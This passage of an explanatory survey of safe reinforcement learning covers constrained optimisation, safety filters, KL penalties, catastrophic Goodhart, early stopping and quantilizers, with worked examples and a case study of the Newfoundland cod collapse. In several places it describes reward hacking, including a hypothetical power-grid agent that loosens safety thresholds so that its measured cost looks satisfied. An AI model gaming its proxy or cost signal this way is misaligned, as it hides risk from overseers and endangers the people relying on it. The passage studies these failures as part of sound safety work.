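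Taking a fixed share of the stock instead of a fixed number of fish removes this edge. If the yearly share is h, the stock changes at the rate

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K) − h N

For any h below r, there is one positive stock size at which growth equals the catch, N = K(1 − h/r), and the stock returns to it from above or below. The yearly catch at that size is hK(1 − h/r), which is highest at h = 0.2. The stock is then 500 and the catch is 100, the same as under the best constant catch. But a bad year reduces the catch as well as the stock, so the stock can recover.

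Small errors in h also barely reduce the catch. A share of 0.18 or 0.22 still gives a yearly catch of 99, with 550 fish left in the sea at the lower share and 450 at the higher. At 0.3 the catch falls to 75, so someone who tracks the catch over time can see that the share is too high well before it reaches 0.4, where the stock disappears. Both rules can produce the same catch in a steady year, so the gain comes entirely from observing the stock and responding to it.

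### The collapse of the Newfoundland cod

Managers of the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador applied such a rule with a wrong estimate of the stock. The yearly catch had peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when large foreign fleets worked the area. After Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles in 1977, managers aimed to take roughly a fifth of the stock each year, which would be the ideal share in the model above.

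But scientists overestimated the cod stock, partly because they relied on how many fish commercial trawlers caught per hour. Those catch rates stayed high as the cod declined, because crews had better equipment and the remaining fish gathered in dense groups. In the model, managers who always believe the stock is twice its real size take 40 per cent of it when they intend to take 20, and eventually destroy it.

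By 1989 the scientists had recognised much of the error and advised a limit of about 125,000 tonnes. The government, concerned about jobs, set it at 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. By the mid-1990s the spawning stock had fallen to around 1 per cent of its earlier size.

Researchers still disagree about the causes. In 1994 the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued that overfishing was responsible, not environmental change. Others point to unusually cold water in the early 1990s and a sharp decline in capelin, the small fish that cod eat. These explanations may be compatible, because in the model poor conditions lower r and so reduce the largest safe catch, while heavy fishing leaves little room for that reduction. A stock with a large buffer might have survived the same cold years.

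The northern cod recovered more slowly than the simple model predicts. With r = 0.4, a stock at 1 per cent of its maximum should recover to half the maximum within about 12 years once fishing stops, but the cod remained scarce for much longer. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. Some researchers blame seals, continued fishing on a smaller scale or a lasting shortage of food. Cod may also breed or survive less well when there are very few of them, which would create a second tipping point that the logistic model leaves out.

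The fishery resembles a policy that earns its reward by using up a reserve, as the hypothetical power-grid agent does when it loosens safety thresholds. While the reserve lasts, the reward is a poor guide to how much remains. A policy that monitored the reserve and slowed down as it shrank would be safer, but only if its estimate did not depend on the same reward, as the cod estimates depended on the trawlers' catches. Saved copies of the policy would be of limited use after a collapse, because restoring its parameters would not restore the reserve.

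## Tests of methods that enforce a known boundary

Methods that enforce a boundary need either a measurable quantity to limit, such as how often a robot touches an obstacle, or a description of the region to avoid, such as the position of a wall and the strength of a car's brakes. Similarly, a fishery can slow down as its stock shrinks only if it can measure the stock.

### Putting a price on cost

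The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step brings a reward and a cost, as in the boundary theorem, and the expected total cost must stay within a limit, d. The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary reward problem by charging for cost. Training maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the penalty weight. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the weight:

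new λ = max(0, old λ + k × (cost − d))

The multiplier therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while the cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

The machine in the earlier example can work slowly or fast and has a cost budget of 2. Working fast adds 2 to the reward and 10 to the cost, or 0.2 of reward per unit of cost. If the penalty per unit of cost, λ, is below 0.2, the machine scores highest by always working fast. If λ is above 0.2, it scores highest by always working slowly. At exactly 0.2, every mixture scores the same. No fixed λ makes the machine settle at a cost of 2, so λ has to keep changing in response to the cost.

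For a given policy, the multiplier λ that solves the Lagrangian problem is also all-or-nothing, either zero or the largest value allowed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this with a smoother response, which kept the average cost within budget in all six settings tested.

### Why the cost swings around its limit

Suppose each update changes the machine's average cost by 0.2 − λ, and k is 0.01. The cost has just reached the limit of 2, with λ still at zero. Once the cost passes the limit, λ starts to rise, but the cost keeps rising too until λ reaches 0.2. That takes about 16 updates, by which time the cost is about 4, twice the limit. The cost then falls, but λ keeps rising until the cost is back to 2. By then λ is about 0.4, which drives the cost down to about 0. Each cycle takes about 63 updates. The average cost over a cycle is 2, as required,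 but the machine is over its limit half the time.

This happens because λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and so it lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same lag in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move among randomly placed hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. They replaced the update with

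λ = max(0, K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × (sum of past violations) + K_D × (latest rise in cost))

The first term is proportional to the current violation, so it responds at once. With K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.01, the machine's cost peaks at about 2.75 instead of 4, then settles at 2 without dropping below it. The integral term is still necessary, because with the proportional term alone, λ could stay at 0.2 only if the cost stayed at 3. The derivative term depends on how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit.

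In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control damped most of the oscillations, and derivative control removed remaining overshoot. A much faster integral term also stopped the oscillations, but it lowered the reward, apparently because the penalty kept jumping between extremes and interrupted learning.

These terms need tuning, and settings that work on one task often fail on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a running estimate of everything else that pushes the cost up or down, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The paper reports up to 74 per cent fewer violations. The method also first sets the limit at the policy's current cost, then tightens it gradually. This prevents sudden jumps in the penalty but allows violations early in training, which is acceptable only where those violations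 do no lasting harm.

A method can keep the average cost under control while some episodes still have very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a task with a simulated car. With the proportional-integral multiplier, the average cost per episode was 13.7, but the worst 10 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 48 and the worst 1 per cent at least 83. An agent with no constraint had a higher average, 19.9, but a lower threshold for its worst 1 per cent, 68. The paper's own method adds information about the budget to the state that the policy observes. It reduced the average cost to 0.22, with about 3 per cent less reward than the multiplier. At least 99 per cent of its episodes had zero cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22. The paper also found no significant difference between the proportional-integral multiplier and the ordinary one, even after much tuning,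 so the damping that Stooke and colleagues achieved may not carry over to every set-up.

### Steering towards the limit from both sides

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on its boundary theorem with an algorithm that splits each update into two parts and has no learned multiplier. The tangential part is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed, so it raises reward without changing cost, at least for small steps. The normal part moves the policy along the cost gradient in proportion to the gap between cost and limit, lowering cost when the policy is over the limit and raising it when the policy is under.

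Suppose a policy has two parameters, the cost gradient is (1, 0) and the reward gradient is (2, 1). The tangential part of the update is (0, 1). If the cost is 0.5 above the limit, the normal part is (−0.5, 0) and the full update is (−0.5, 1). If the cost is 0.5 below the limit, the full update is (0.5, 1). The Lagrangian method would make the same two updates with multipliers of 2.5 and 1.5. The boundary-seeking method calculates the equivalent multiplier from the current gap, so it doesn't have to wait for an accumulated penalty to shrink. On the machine, the cost would close a fixed fraction of its gap to 2 at each update and never overshoot.

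That holds when the measurements are exact. The proof that the cost converges to the limit also assumes exact gradients and steps that shrink over time, while real training has to estimate both the gradients and the gap. The only benchmark was a navigation task for a simple simulated robot. The method earned more reward than two alternatives, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while the costs of both alternatives settled well below it. The comparison did not include a Lagrangian method, so it doesn't show whether the new update keeps the cost closer to the limit than a well-tuned multiplier does.

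Using the whole budget makes sense when the budget is for something like fuel or wear, where a small overrun does little harm. It is unwise when the limit sits at a cliff edge, and the update can even push a policy over an edge that it would have avoided by following the reward. Suppose the dial is mistakenly capped at 1.2. The dial has one parameter, so the tangential part is zero and the reward has no influence. Starting from 0.9, the method raises the setting to 1.2, past the drop at 1. An ordinary multiplier cannot fall below zero, so it never rewards a policy for using more of the budget. With that multiplier, a noisy policy that had sampled some falls would turn back before the edge.

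### Safe now but unable to stop

Both kinds of update respond to costs that have already occurred, which can be too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything, and a cost that counts collisions is still zero. But even at full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second.

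Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define the safe set as the states that break no constraint, and a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy will never break one. With full braking, the car's feasible set contains every state at least v²/10 from the wall, where v is the car's speed. A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 needs twice that distance, so its feasible set is smaller. The cliff edge that matters for decisions is the edge of the largest feasible set, which the car crosses some time before it crashes.

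A barrier condition keeps the car inside that set by limiting how fast its margin may shrink. Here the margin h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −κ h

where κ sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the car brakes at rate b, the distance falls by v metres per second and the stopping distance falls by v b/5, so the condition becomes

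b ≥ 5 − 5 κ h / v

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, this requires the following braking.

| Distance to wall | Margin | Braking required, κ = 0.5 | Braking required, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3.75 | 0 |
| 45 m | 5 m | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 | 5 |

A small κ makes the car slow down early and gently. Starting 80 metres from the wall, the car takes about 4.6 seconds to come within 10 metres of it, compared with 4.0 seconds for one that brakes fully at the last moment.

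### Filters that correct an action

A safety filter applies such a condition to another policy's decisions. If the condition requires braking of at least 2.5 and the policy proposes 1, the filter changes the action to 2.5. It leaves a proposal of 3 unchanged. The policy can be any neural network, even a poorly understood one, because safety depends only on the filter.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, studied filters that choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, and showed that this may not be the best safe action. Suppose the proposed action would drive a car straight into an obstacle. Steering 5 degrees left is safe but leads into a queue, with a value of 2, while steering 8 degrees right is also safe and leads into a clear lane, with a value of 7. The filter steers left because that is the smaller change. Gros and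 colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value instead.

Filters can also distort training. If the filter turns proposals of 1 and 2 into the same braking of 2.5, the difference between them has no effect. If the learning algorithm doesn't account for the filter, it may still attribute the result to the proposal. Gros and colleagues derive a correction to the policy gradient that removes the parts of a change in the proposal that the filter would cancel.

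Choosing the safe action with the highest value still loses reward if the values ignore the filter's future interventions. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this loss exactly for an object on a line that must stay between −1 and 1 but earns the most reward near 1.2. Like the car, the object has limited power to brake. All the filters they tried prevented every violation. A filter that intervened only at the last moment, and took the safest action, lost 0.45 of total discounted reward on average compared with the best safe policy. Choosing the nearest safe action lost 0.30. Choosing the safe action with the highest value also lost 0.30, because the values assumed that the object could cross the boundary later. Recalculating the values with only safe actions allowed removes this loss. Q-learning makes a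 similar mistake beside the cliff when it values squares as if its random moves would stop. Rao and colleagues regard the filters as already near-optimal on this small problem, but the losses were much larger on their harder tasks.

### Tightening the limit

A designer who can only estimate the cost can allow for uncertainty by setting the working limit below the real one. If the machine's cost varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 4, its average over 100 steps has a standard error of 0.4. An allowance of two standard errors lowers the working limit from 2 to 1.2 and the best reward from 1.4 to 1.24. After 10,000 steps, the standard error is 0.04, the working limit is 1.92 and the best reward is 1.38. More data therefore reduces the reward lost to sampling error, but it does not remove the need for a margin for execution noise.

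Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, used this idea to explore without breaking the limit. Their algorithm starts with a policy that the designers already know to be safe, with a cost below the limit. It runs this policy repeatedly to estimate the cost of each state and action, and makes each estimate pessimistic by adding an allowance that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Once the safe policy's pessimistic cost is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit, the algorithm may try other policies. It considers only those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, which keeps them safe even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Among these, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, which favours actions it has rarely tried. As the allowances shrink, the set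 of permitted policies grows outward from the known one.

They prove that, with a probability as high as the designers choose, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit. The algorithm gives up some reward to achieve this, and the bound on that loss is inversely proportional to the gap between the limit and the safe policy's expected cost. With a limit of 2, a safe policy that costs 1.9 gives a bound at least ten times as large as one that costs 1.

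"Zero violation" here refers to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, an environment that does not change between episodes, and cost measurements that are right on average. Its constants are also large. For example, a world might have ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, where each step costs between 0 and 1, the limit is 2 and the safe policy costs 1. For a run of 10 billion episodes and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formulas require about 150 million repetitions of the safe policy before the algorithm may try anything else, even if that policy visits the same states every time. A practical version would have to use smaller allowances than the proof does.

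A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues is for designers who know how low a safe policy's cost can be but do not have such a policy. It combines a multiplier with an allowance that shrinks over time, which keeps the total excess cost below a fixed bound however long training lasts. But in that total, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, so violations early in training are still possible.

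Some tasks require safety at every step. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) shows that an algorithm for such tasks must know in advance which states each action might lead to, though not how likely they are. It may enter a dangerous state if that state is missing from this information, and it may avoid the best action forever if the information includes a dangerous state that can never occur. It must also start with a policy known to complete the task safely, because otherwise its first attempt could be unsafe. The robot on the island could sense its distance to the water but had no such policy.

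### Violations and lost reward in recent tests

Hao and colleagues tested their method, CCPO, on a car approaching an obstacle. CCPO learns a risk signal from experience. In its simplest form, the signal is a number slightly below 1 raised to the power of the number of steps before the first violation. With 0.99, the risk is 0.13 when a crash is 200 steps away and 0.82 when it is 20 steps away, so the policy receives a risk signal long before the first collision. When the gradients for reducing risk and raising reward conflict, CCPO removes the conflicting part of each before combining them.

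CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, at a cost 1.05 per cent above the best possible. CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within the limit, also stopped in time from all 15, but its cost was 39 per cent above the best possible. PPO with a multiplier and two other methods failed to stop in time from at least one position.

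Hao and colleagues also ran four navigation tasks. The table gives results for the simplest robot and a racing car. Feasible region iteration (FRI) gradually enlarges the set of states it estimates to be feasible.

| Method | Simple robot: violations | Simple robot: return | Racing car: violations | Racing car: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% | 23.7 | 4.5% | 13.9 |
| FRI | 4.8% | 18.1 | 83.6% | 25.9 |
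| CPO | 50.2% | 22.4 | 26.1% | 17.7 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 46.5% | 19.3 | 17.6% | 3.3 |

With the simple robot, CCPO had the highest return and a low violation rate. With the racing car, its return was 22 per cent lower than CPO's, but it had far fewer violations. FRI got the highest return with the car by violating the constraint in most episodes, although it had been among the safest methods with the simple robot. The violation rate is a harsh measure for CPO and the multiplier, which limit average cost rather than how often violations occur.

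Rao and colleagues compared filters with methods that learn reward and safety together. Their own method, JointSAC, trains one policy on a value that combines the two. They used 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary kept pushing the robot, trying to make it fall or exceed a speed limit.

| Task | Filter: reward / cost | PPO with a multiplier: reward / cost | JointSAC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
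| Hopper, must not fall | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 3,267 / 0.03 |
| Ant, speed limit | 633 / 0 | 63 / 1.03 | 941 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 1,783 / 0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 2,057 / 0.02 |

Across all 11 tasks, the filtered policy earned between 28 and 100 per cent of JointSAC's reward. The filter had to intervene often because the policy's training did not account for safety. A policy trained with the filter in place might have done better.

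The multiplier's cost of 152.87 on HalfCheetah is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 341. One run with a cost of about 764 and four with almost none would produce almost exactly these figures. A developer who trained only one policy would therefore probably have seen a safe one, and might have concluded that the method was reliable.

JointSAC's advantage depends on a scale factor that sets how much safety counts relative to reward. On the object that had to stay between −1 and 1, a factor of 20,000 gave the best safe policy. A factor of 10,000 lost more reward than any filter, and 1,000 lost more than ten times as much as the worst filter. For the robots, the researchers chose the largest factor that caused neither violations nor unstable training. Finding that value by trial and error may cause violations, which matters if the trials run on a real robot.

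### When the model or the cost signal is wrong

A filter's reliability depends on how accurately it describes the boundary. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. A filter that waits until the car is 40 metres from the wall before braking lets it hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. The barrier condition with κ = 2 reduces the impact speed to about 7 metres per second. With κ = 0.5, the car never needs to brake harder than about 3.7 m/s², so it stops safely even though the filter's model of the brakes is wrong.

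Gradual braking helps less against a faulty distance sensor. If the wall is 5 metres closer than the sensor indicates, the last-moment filter lets the car hit it at about 7 metres per second, and the condition with κ = 0.5 lets the car hit it at nearly 5 metres per second. Subtracting 5 metres from every reading would prevent both crashes. A designer therefore has to know which errors are likely, because a margin that protects against one error may do little against another.

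Learned boundaries also contain errors. Hao and colleagues' risk signal matched the true edge of the feasible set over most of the car's possible states, but was less accurate in states the car had rarely visited. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns a separate multiplier for each state, warns that a network can spread high penalties from a hazard to safe places near it. That error only reduces reward, but spreading low penalties to a hazard would make it look safe. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee, which applies to exact tables of values, no longer strictly holds when a neural network approximates those values.

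A measured cost is also a proxy, and pressure to earn reward can push a policy to exploit its errors. If the meter records only five-sixths of the machine's real cost, a policy that keeps the reading at 2 has a real cost of 2.4. If the designers of the hypothetical power-grid agent had limited the number of protective shutdowns, the agent could have lowered its measured cost by loosening the safety thresholds, even though this would have brought a blackout closer. The constraint would still have appeared satisfied, and a boundary-seeking update might even have treated the lower reading as unused budget.

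## Tests of methods that limit optimisation when the boundary is unknown

Often nobody knows where the edge is or which measurement would reveal it. Designers can still limit how far each update moves the policy, how far the policy ends up from behaviour they trust, or how strongly it favours the highest scores. Such limits can reduce reward even when there is no edge nearby, and they keep the policy safe only if they happen to be tight enough to stop it before the edge.

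### Small steps

A trust region is a neighbourhood of the current policy within which designers trust their estimate of what an update will do. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) looks for the update with the highest estimated reward among those that stay within a small KL divergence of the current policy. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes TRPO as highly inefficient, because every update means solving a constrained problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a simpler objective, which PPO maximises:

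average of min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here r is the new probability of a sampled action divided by its old probability. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 10 per cent. Raising it to 12 per cent improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. For a bad action that also started at 10 per cent, the objective stops rewarding reductions below 8 per cent. Because the formula takes a minimum, the objective still rewards raising the good action's probability if an update has mistakenly pushed it down to 5 per cent.

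Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the updates raised the reward on seven simulated robot tasks. They ran each version of the objective three times per task and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without any limit on the updates, the score averaged −0.39, because one robot ended up far worse than random. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74.

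PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how much it changes in total. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as constraining the change in a single update. After each round of training, the new policy becomes the reference for the next, so a probability of 1 per cent that grows by a fifth each round reaches 6 per cent after 10 rounds and 95 per cent after 25. Clipping is also not a hard limit, because it removes the incentive to move a probability out of range, but an update that improves other actions can still do so.

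Small steps make falls appear gradually. If a policy goes over the edge in one attempt in 1,000 because of a single decision, an update that stays within the range raises this to at most 1.2 in 1,000. With an accurate reward, later updates can then move the policy back from the edge, which may be part of why PPO lost so little at the cliffs that hurt A2C. If the proxy reward doesn't register the falls, small steps only delay them.

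### Staying near a base policy

A penalty for moving away from a fixed base policy limits the total distance. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

where a larger β holds the policy closer. For language models, the base policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Goldilocks' Law, which says that some combination of proxy and pressure improves on the base policy, concerns penalties of this kind.

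KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a rare outcome vastly more likely without moving far. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can defeat the penalty if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Their proof picks a very high proxy reward, t, and changes the base policy only so that it exceeds t more often. If this happens with probability 10/t, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly

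(10/t) × ln[(10/t) / (base policy's chance of exceeding t)]

The table compares a heavy tail, where the base policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Proxy reward exceeded (t) | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

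In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the base policy in all but one attempt in 100,000, yet its average proxy reward has risen by at least 10 while its true reward has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, since a policy no better than its base may do no harm. The danger is greater if the extreme outputs are destructive. A KL divergence of 1 is enough to raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5 per cent.

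Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. But they note that in practice, errors do not seem to be independent. For example, a model that rewards long answers makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others.

Researchers examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail the scores of real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with high scores. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the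 time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 but gained less than 0.03 in reward, so this was a poor way to gain reward despite the KL penalty.

These tests suggest light-tailed errors, but they cover only two fairly small models, and the search may have missed extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked so far. They suggest bounding the reward, which removes the unlimited payoffs in the table. However, the proxy in the railway example was bounded between 0 and 1, and crashes still came to dominate as optimisation pressure increased.

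### Stopping early

In language-model experiments, the true score often rises and then falls, so stopping at the right time would avoid the loss. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop, using the occupancy measures that also appear in the proof of the boundary theorem. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and these points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat walls. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies that lie further in that direction earn more reward.

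Suppose the proxy and true rewards point 45 degrees apart. Away from the walls, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to move straight in its direction, which also raises the true reward. When the path meets a wall, it has to follow the wall. If this turns the path 30 degrees from the proxy's direction, and further from the true reward's, the path is 75 degrees from the true reward's direction and the true reward still rises slowly. If another wall increases the turn to 60 degrees, the path is 105 degrees from the true reward's direction, so the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising at half its original rate.

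The designers cannot see the true reward's direction, but they can measure how quickly the proxy rises per unit of distance. This rate shows how far the walls have turned the path. If the designers know that the two rewards are at most θ degrees apart, the true reward cannot fall until the turn exceeds 90 − θ degrees. They should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × gain away from the walls

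With θ at 45 degrees, they stop when the rate drops below 71 per cent of its original value. In the example, they would continue along the first wall, where the rate is 87 per cent, and stop at the second, where it is 50 per cent. With θ at 10 degrees, they could continue until the rate fell below 17 per cent. If the path always takes the steepest route, the rate never recovers after a fall, so there is no reason to continue in the hope that it will.

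Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including gridworlds, cliff grids and randomly generated tasks. They sampled a true reward and proxies at various distances from it, which gave 30,400 cases. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. That figure counts even tiny falls and depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't show how often real proxies fail. The rule prevented all of these falls.

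On average, the rule also gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within θ degrees might fall, even though the actual one might have kept rising for much longer. It gave up less when θ was small, but if the designers underestimate θ, the policy can lose as much true reward as it would have without the rule.

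Estimating θ is difficult. In comments on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader objected that proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the true reward in unfamiliar situations, as when a bounty on dead snakes worked until people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers agreed that their measure will often differ from how close two rewards seem. It weights every action in every state equally, including unobserved ones, so a proxy that looks nearly perfect on familiar cases may have a large θ. Another reader doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. The method is therefore more useful as an explanation of why proxy and true reward diverge than as a ready-made safeguard for large models.

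### Choosing at random among good options

A quantilizer relies on a trusted base policy instead of an estimate of the proxy's error. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. The quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often the base policy takes it. It imitates the base policy when q is 1 and becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the base policy might take as q approaches 0.

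The guarantee follows from the rescaling. The actions that remain have a total base probability of q, and dividing by q makes their probabilities sum to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability and h(a) is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

expected harm = sum of Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) h(a)

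If the base policy causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which action is catastrophic, or that such an action exists.

This limits rare events much more tightly than a KL penalty does. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q), which equals 1 when q is about 0.37. At that setting, the quantilizer can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most 2.7 in a million, whereas a policy constrained only to a KL divergence of 1 could raise it to 9.5 per cent.

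Suppose people set the dial to 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the proxy reward is x everywhere. They almost never go over the edge, because it is five standard deviations from their average.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy reward | Chance of going over | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00003% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.003% | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.3% | 0.86 |
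| 0.00001 | 0.95 | 2.9% | 0.63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 29% | −2.16 |

A moderate q achieves much of the available reward without any information about the edge. A very small q is disastrous, and the proxy reward doesn't indicate the value of q at which this change happens.

The guarantee depends on how rarely the base policy takes disastrous actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If 1% of the base policy's actions are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has no useful guarantee, because all the actions it keeps might be disastrous. Human behaviour is a natural choice of base policy, but people make mistakes and have little experience of some tasks that designers might want an AI system to do.

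Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A risk of one in 10,000 per decision becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1 per cent for the base policy. Plans with several steps can be worse still, because a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as the base policy would. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps limits the increase to a factor of 100, but then the designers need a base policy for whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

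Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified a further condition for a quantilizer's guarantee, which is that the effects the proxy ignores can't be arbitrarily good as well as bad. If they can, and designers know only that the base policy's unmeasured effects are good on average, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because large benefits can offset large harms in that average. Suppose the top 1 per cent of actions by proxy score do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm each, and the rest do about 10 units of unmeasured good. The base policy's average is about zero, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 does 1,000 units of harm every time.

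Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. The proxies rewarded a car for moving right instead of reaching a finish line, a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of hopping, and a pinball player for a score it could raise by trapping the ball. The quantilizers learned from the best human attempts and beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the human attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

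Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball. There were 380 recorded games, so the top 1 per cent contained about four, which is very little to learn from. A learned quantilizer only approximates the one in the proof, and the approximation gets harder as q shrinks.

Some researchers doubt that such limits are worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly would significantly reduce an agent's performance, because it restricts everything the agent plans and does. The paper gives more support to limiting how far ahead an agent optimises, citing experiments in which short-sighted training with approval feedback prevented multi-step reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues also found that over-optimisation was less severe in short-sighted agents. A shorter horizon is unlikely to help with a catastrophe only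 one step away.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

An optimiser that averages over all outcomes may choose a policy that occasionally falls off the cliff if it earns more reward the rest of the time. Risk-averse objectives give bad outcomes more weight. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent.

Suppose one policy on the dial earns 0.9 in 99 per cent of attempts and −10 in the rest, while another always earns 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.79. Its worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent of falls and another 4 per cent of ordinary attempts, so its CVaR is

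(1 × −10 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = −1.28

The second policy's CVaR is 0.7, so an optimiser that maximises CVaR would choose it.

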